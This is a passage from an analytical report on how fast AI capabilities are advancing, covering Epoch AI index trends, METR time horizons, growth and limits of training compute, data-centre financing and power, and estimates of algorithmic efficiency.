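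April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. The early date may result from the method. Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet, so if scores jumped suddenly, the line would have to start rising before the jump.

Epoch AI's later analysis allowed a gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning trend lines. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a difference of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. The slower rate is also lower in this analysis because the non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4, leaves out the reasoning models that overtook it, and continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

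Claude Fable 5 set the last record in this analysis, with 162.5 points in June 2026. By mid-August no other model had beaten it, and the record was 2 points below the trend line. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since and now top the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Fable 5.2 reportedly scored about 174, but this is unconfirmed. That would be a gain of 11.5 points in five months, when a 12-point step usually takes twice as long. It would also be at the top of the range projected from Epoch AI's trend for that date, about 164 to 174. Even if the score is right, one model at the edge of the expected range is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

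Epoch AI recalculates old scores, so scores from different editions of the index can't be compared directly. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 152.0 to 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis but led it by 153.3 to 153.1 in the later one.

### How long a 12-point gain takes

The next table lists several models that held the record, either overall or among non-reasoning models, along with the first later model that scored at least 12 points higher than each. All scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

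| Starting model | Release | First model 12 points higher | Gain | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | o1 | 16.5 | 21.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | o1 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | o1 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | GPT-5 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 10.1 |

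The 12-point step took about 21 months from GPT-4 and about 10 months from GPT-5. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because o1 scored well over 12 points above GPT-4. If scores had risen evenly between releases, the best score would have passed the 12-point mark about 19 months after GPT-4 and 9 months after GPT-5.

Nearly all of the gain in those 21 months came in the last ten. GPT-4 was about 3 points above the trend when it came out, and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, scored only 0.3 points more. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 is the fastest in the table because it includes the jump to reasoning models.

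For each starting model in the table from o1-mini onwards, the 12-point step has taken 10 to 12 months, with no clear tendency to shorten. Starting from GPT-5 Pro instead gives 8 months, but Fable 5 passed the 12-point mark by only 0.2 points. The result for GPT-5 is also fragile, because in an earlier edition of the index neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Fable 5 was 12 points above it.

The yardstick is 12 points because the recent trend produces that gain in about ten months, so its match with the 8-to-12-month rule of thumb is not independent evidence for the rule. The yardstick is useful for detecting a change in pace. If the next few 12-point gains take six months each, or eighteen, progress will have sped up or slowed down, whatever the companies call their models.

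One company can also speed up while the field does not. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, some observers suspected that progress had accelerated. Todd noted that outside estimates put the model on trend on the ECI, while on Anthropic's own version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two months. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks that a model carries out on its own over many steps. A reader replied that the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures. If so, different tests can't explain the difference.

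Todd also considered that Anthropic might only have been catching up, and Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic gained 19.5 points in less than 13 months between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5, while the best score from any company rose by 15.4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR later found that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this finding also covers only one company.

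### How fast time horizons double

METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times, which are shorter for more recent periods.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

Small changes in the doubling time greatly change growth over a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth implies a doubling every 110 days, while the four-month doubling that most later accounts use implies eightfold growth.

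In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling and lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, which sets the trend back by roughly a month and barely changes its slope.

The index and the time horizons are fairly consistent with each other. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. A 12-point gain would make it about five times as long.

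The horizons of the best models are now too long for METR to measure well. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Todd estimated a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for the same model, but the longest task in the set was 30 hours.

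The 80% horizon is shorter, so the tasks can measure it for longer. Todd calculated that Mythos should reach about 6 hours at 80% if Anthropic's index was a good guide, and called this a key result to watch. Naam gives METR's result as 4 hours. That is less than Todd calculated, but about four times his figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new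 AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks make it possible to measure higher levels of capability in work that a computer can check, but they don't show how well a model would do work that depends on judgement.

### Benchmarks and real work

Many forecasts rely on METR's trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR was more careful when it introduced the measure in 2025. It wrote that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the rapid gains related to real-world effects.

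Naam argued in November 2026 that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they favour tidy problems over messier ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often agents succeed in the companies' own work. From these data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

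Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this and points out that METR and the AI Futures Project had both expected a gap. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

The predicted horizons are uncertain. A 33-fold gap from 16 minutes implies a predicted horizon of almost 9 hours, more than twice the 4 hours that Naam gives for the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart. The gap at OpenAI is 15-fold if measured against those 4 hours, though that figure is for a model from early 2026. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

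Hong also found a gap, without relying on time horizons. She tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's real work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is good evidence that a model with a high ECI score can't necessarily replace an employee. It doesn't show how fast models are improving, since a model can improve a great deal and still fall short of a fixed standard.

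A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would matter little for the pace of progress. If real work lagged 33-fold behind the benchmarks but grew equally fast, it would be about five doublings, or 20 months, behind. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October.

OpenAI's own figures look better than that. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

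Putting these percentages into METR's formula shows how both accounts can be right. If the tasks in each group are near the middle of their range, the 50% horizon in OpenAI's work grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much more likely to finish a long task but hardly more reliable on short ones.

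The 80% result is the less reliable of the two because it extends a curve based on tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Success rates will understate the improvement if researchers assign harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks suit an agent. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models.

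## Growth in computing power and what could slow it

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At a fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, so a company that starts a large training run ten months after its last one can use about 3.8 times as much. The supply of money, electricity, chips and data centres has grown more slowly, and a shortage of any of them could slow the growth of training compute.

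### Where the growth comes from

The compute in a training run depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each and found that the number of chips rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models in the data lack one or more of the three figures.

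Training compute grows because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more performance. Training costs now rise about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as a year earlier. Together these rates give roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found a slower rise in costs, 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Even at that rate, the largest runs were projected to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

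Training runs are unlikely to get much longer than a year, as Epoch AI notes in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. When they stop lengthening, annual growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about threefold unless developers add chips faster. A 3.8-fold increase would then take about 14 months instead of ten.

Training compute has also grown faster than the supply of chips. The table shows how long several quantities take to grow 3.8-fold at their recent rates. The figures for OpenAI and the world's installed compute come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which describes them as tentative.

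| Quantity | Growth in a year | Months to grow 3.8-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 10 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | 4-fold | 12 |
| AI compute installed worldwide, 2025 | 3-fold | 15 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 18 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 40 |

A company can increase the size of its training runs faster than its total compute only by giving training a larger share of that compute. Its total compute can grow faster than the world's only if it takes a larger share of the world's chips, and both shares have a limit.

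### Better models without larger runs

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years, so generations that arrive every 8 to 12 months can't each bring an increase that large. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to keep to the old pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

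OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods behind reasoning models then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could instead be pretrained for $20 million, with the same spending on post-training.

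OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. The saving applied only to the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

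The fivefold trend describes the models that used the most compute, which weren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI expected larger runs to return with GPT-6, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total cost. Increasing post-training further would then be about as expensive as increasing the whole budget.

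Outsiders can't yet check that prediction, because there are no reliable compute estimates for the closed models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra is known to have used more than 100,000 GPUs, but its compute can't be calculated without also knowing how long the run lasted and what share of the chips' capacity it used. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so fivefold annual growth would put the largest runs of December 2026 at about ten times that amount. It isn't known whether any company has reached that level.

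### Capital

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centres that AI companies use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their combined capital spending passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year.

Most of the spending figures for 2027 are outsiders' forecasts. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Colette Kress of Nvidia forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on a German investment site. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an interest in a high forecast. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has promised a large increase but has not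 given a figure.

Compute can grow faster than spending because chips improve. If spending rises 1.7-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measures. Bank of America's upper figure would mean spending growth of about 1.6-fold, slightly less than 1.7-fold, if it covers the same four companies.

But the companies are running short of their own cash. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had a free cash flow (what remains after operating costs and capital spending) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. After the results, the market value of the largest technology companies fell by almost $900 billion. Five of them had already issued $218 billion of bonds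 in the first nine months of the year.

Companies' spending plans for later years differ widely. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027, compared with a total investment budget of $88 billion for 2026. Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion in future purchases, which would make it difficult to stop spending suddenly.

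AI companies' revenue is the strongest evidence that the spending can continue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic reportedly accounted for $65 billion of that. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI depends more on investors. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while its revenue in August was a little over $40 billion a year.

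These comparisons overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

AI companies also don't have to pay for the hardware up front. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments will repay the debt. If they stop, the chip company Broadcom must cover most losses on $30 billion of it. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and earns investors 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt. Five data centre projects for Anthropic raised another $15.2 billion in a similar way, with Google's support.

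Anthropic announced the programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Financing looks less secure in a downturn, because most of the debt depends on guarantees from Anthropic's own suppliers. If Anthropic stopped paying, those suppliers would lose a large customer just as they had to cover its debts.

### Electric power and grid connections

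AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One gigawatt can supply roughly a million American homes. OpenAI's rented data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

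OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of those two years, so a lack of power hadn't yet slowed its growth much. Its computing power grew even faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. The company internally forecasts a power capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, somewhat more slowly than before.

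The scarce resource is a site with a large grid connection, finished connection work and permits. Anthropic's supplier Fluidstack dealt with this shortage by working with several developers that already controlled such sites. Its five projects have a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, but the largest has only 0.43 gigawatts.

A developer can also spread one training run across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so a run that needs a gigawatt doesn't need a single gigawatt connection. But companies that lease sites already connected to the grid are using up connections that others spent years obtaining. Later growth will depend more on how fast grids can add new ones.

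### Chips and memory

In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Factories could make enough of the processors.

Chip supply remained tight in 2026, and the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A company that runs short must choose between serving customers and training its next model, since the same chips can do both.

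Chip production is still growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold rise in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in total by the end of 2025.

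The leading AI companies can also increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five.

After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's. Even with better chips, quadrupling it every year would require global AI spending, which may be about $1 trillion in 2027, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Its analysis implies a slowdown around the end of the decade, or sooner if other developers also take a larger share.

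### Construction time and the 2030 forecast

A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, more than twice as long as the supposed release cycle. Companies build several at once, so a new site can still open every few months. But they must decide now on many of the sites they want to use in late 2028. If they build too little, they can't correct the mistake within one cycle.

The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest now is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another site reaches that size first, the doubling time from Colossus 2 to Hyperion will be about 11 months.

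Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the $50 billion it had expected, because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects some of the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027. A delay like that could push back a training run by months without changing how much Microsoft eventually builds.

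In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It examined power, chip production, training data and the time signals take to travel between chips, and concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 400 times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Training compute could still reach that level by the end of 2030 if it grew only roughly threefold a year after Grok 4's release.

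The study's warning about packaging and memory also proved justified. But the study assessed what was technically feasible and left open whether companies would pay for it. Epoch AI's later work gives much more weight to funding, because the leading companies can't keep adding computing power by taking chips from everyone else.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay more capable models. Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that need compute of their own. In the long run this gives

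growth of time horizon = *γ* (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

where *γ* is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and *r* is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more compute for experiments. Growth here is logarithmic, so going from fourfold to twofold a year halves it. If *γ* and *r* stay constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons.

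The team puts *γ* at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for *r*. With these values, fourfold annual growth in compute produces 3.4-fold annual growth in time horizons, close to the seven-month doubling that METR first reported.

To test whether *γ* is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and one slope fitted both families well, though the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the test decisive.

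The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. On that projection, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

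Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays. When the team let *γ* fall as compute rises, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as a second source of better algorithms made less difference. With them included, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

The forecast dates already look too late. Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of 16 hours or more. If horizons doubled every four months from there, they would reach a working month of 167 hours by mid-2027, about two years before the date the team forecast for a scenario with no slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* points out that horizons began to grow faster in 2024 although growth in compute did not speed up, so horizons seem to depend less on compute than the model assumes.

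A temporary boost from reinforcement learning could explain this, and the old relationship might return once the boost ends. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems improve algorithms without more compute. The model is more useful for estimating how much a slowdown would matter than for predicting when particular milestones will be reached.

### If spending stopped rising

Compute would keep growing even if companies spent the same amount on chips every year. Suppose the world's stock of computing power has just tripled in a year, and chip performance per dollar continues to grow 1.49-fold a year. If spending stayed flat and no old chips were retired, the stock would double the next year, then grow 1.7-fold the year after and 1.6-fold in the third. Growth would gradually slow to 1.49-fold a year.

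At that final rate, the 3.8-fold increase that now takes ten months would take 40 months. It could take longer, because the 1.49 figure covers only the period since 2023, which includes the switch to a much better generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the historical gain was about 30% a year. If chips improve only that fast, a 3.8-fold increase would take about five years.

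If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion to growth in compute, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, a step in capability that takes ten months when compute grows fourfold a year would take almost three years if compute grew 1.49-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about flat spending, and estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year, mostly because of better algorithms. Their estimate assumes that algorithms would keep improving as fast as before, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model that progress would slow because researchers would have less new compute for experiments.

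## Getting more capability from the same compute

If companies stopped adding compute, all further progress would have to come from better algorithms and better data, which both count as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability each year by a factor of ten as a best guess, with a plausible range of two to fifty. The range is wide because outsiders can only infer the rate from finished models and often have to guess how much compute those models used.

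### Two ways to measure it

The more direct method is to pick a level of performance and measure how little compute later models needed to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition by rebuilding 15 open models. By 2019, matching AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less compute than the original. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

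Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that how much better algorithms seem to matter depends on the performance level chosen as the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. The same method might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

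The other method is statistical. Researchers estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from a formula for a model's prediction error:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the error that no model can remove. The paper lets each parameter and token count for more every year, then finds the yearly growth that best fits the errors of 230 models from 2012 to 2023. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every eight months, or fell about threefold a year.

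That estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the forecast of a compute slowdown, has argued that this could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

### How Ho and colleagues reached a factor of six

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the statistical method to newer models. They used the scoring system behind the ECI to rate 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute like this:

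*S* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*S* is the capability score and *F* is the training compute in FLOP. The slope *k* is how much the score rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data.

They first estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share the same algorithms and data. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so comparing all models would have attributed some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168.

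With *k* fixed, the team could calculate *b* for every model whose compute was known. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. This estimate excludes distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output and so benefit from compute not counted in their own total.

If better algorithms add 0.297 to the score, a developer can reach the same score with about one-sixth of the compute, because reducing *k* ln *F* by 0.297 means dividing the compute *F* by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

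The best score rose by about 0.55 a year in total, so algorithms account for slightly more than half of the improvement, or about 7 of the 13 points gained each year on the ECI's scale. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to account for the rest. This is close to the measured trend, which suggests that the central estimate is at least reasonable.

The uncertainty is still very large, mainly because of *k*. With the value from Llama 2, compute needs fall by a factor of about 4 a year, and with the value from Llama 3.1 they fall by a factor of 20. Compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family differs, and they distrust its result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, estimates of the annual reduction range from a factor of 1, meaning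 no progress, to a factor of 50.

### Catching up is easier than moving ahead

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025, using their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For every fifth point on the index, he found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction in compute.

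The median saving was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was 57-fold. His overall estimate is 20-fold, and he puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between 2 and 200.

The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The highest came from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less. A week of research can't explain that difference. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

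Ho and colleagues also tried the direct method as a check and got a median of about 10, with a range from 2 to 400. They warn that the method can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If developers repeated that saving every month, they would need 240 million times less compute after a year.

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. These developers have advantages that the first one lacked. They know the goal is possible, and they may know how someone else reached it. They can also use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing "teacher" model. An early example was DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

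A developer can distil existing models to catch up, but to surpass them all it has to find better methods or use more compute. Progress at the frontier is therefore probably slower than catching up. It is also much harder to measure, because researchers would need to know how well the methods of 2023 would have worked with the compute of 2025, and nobody has tested this.

Higher running costs also offset part of the saving in training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the saving would be 40-fold a year, but the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and Scher found that it cost more to run.

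| Estimate | Models covered | What it measures | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012 to 2023 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Progress among the most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | 2023 to 2025 | Catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | Recent models | All training, as a best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

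The newer estimates are higher partly because they include some gains from post-training, where reasoning methods alone cut the compute needed for a given capability roughly tenfold. But companies publish very little about their post-training compute, so none of the estimates properly accounts for it.

Three sources put the yearly gain at a factor of 3 or 4: the 2024 estimate for pretraining, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of what customers pay to run models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, argues that these figures describe quite different things. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for any one rate.

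### Gains that appear only at large scale

GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because the two models don't look that different in design.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of that progress known inventions can explain. The researchers took a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

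The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with allowances for better data and other changes that the team didn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold, while the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

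Scale could explain most of the difference. When the team trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that trend continued to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of a notable training run in 2023, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

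A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data had a similar effect. An influential rule from 2020 devoted too much compute to size. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wastes little compute in a small training run but more in a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from correcting it was 3.7-fold by 2023.

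All the other improvements counted contribute only a 2.6-fold gain. Combined with the two changes that depend on scale, they bring the total to about 3,360-fold over the period, or 2.1-fold a year. Those two changes account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

This conclusion relies on a very long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the runs the team wanted to explain. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning. The 2024 paper estimated only a sevenfold gain from the transformer, or about 20% of all progress, but noted that this could be too low if transformers make better use of extra compute. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most of the progress to many small improvements.

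Better data could also explain the missing gains. Epoch AI thinks it accounts for much of the recent progress, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A method that works better only at larger scale can't explain that improvement.

### Why a single efficiency figure misleads

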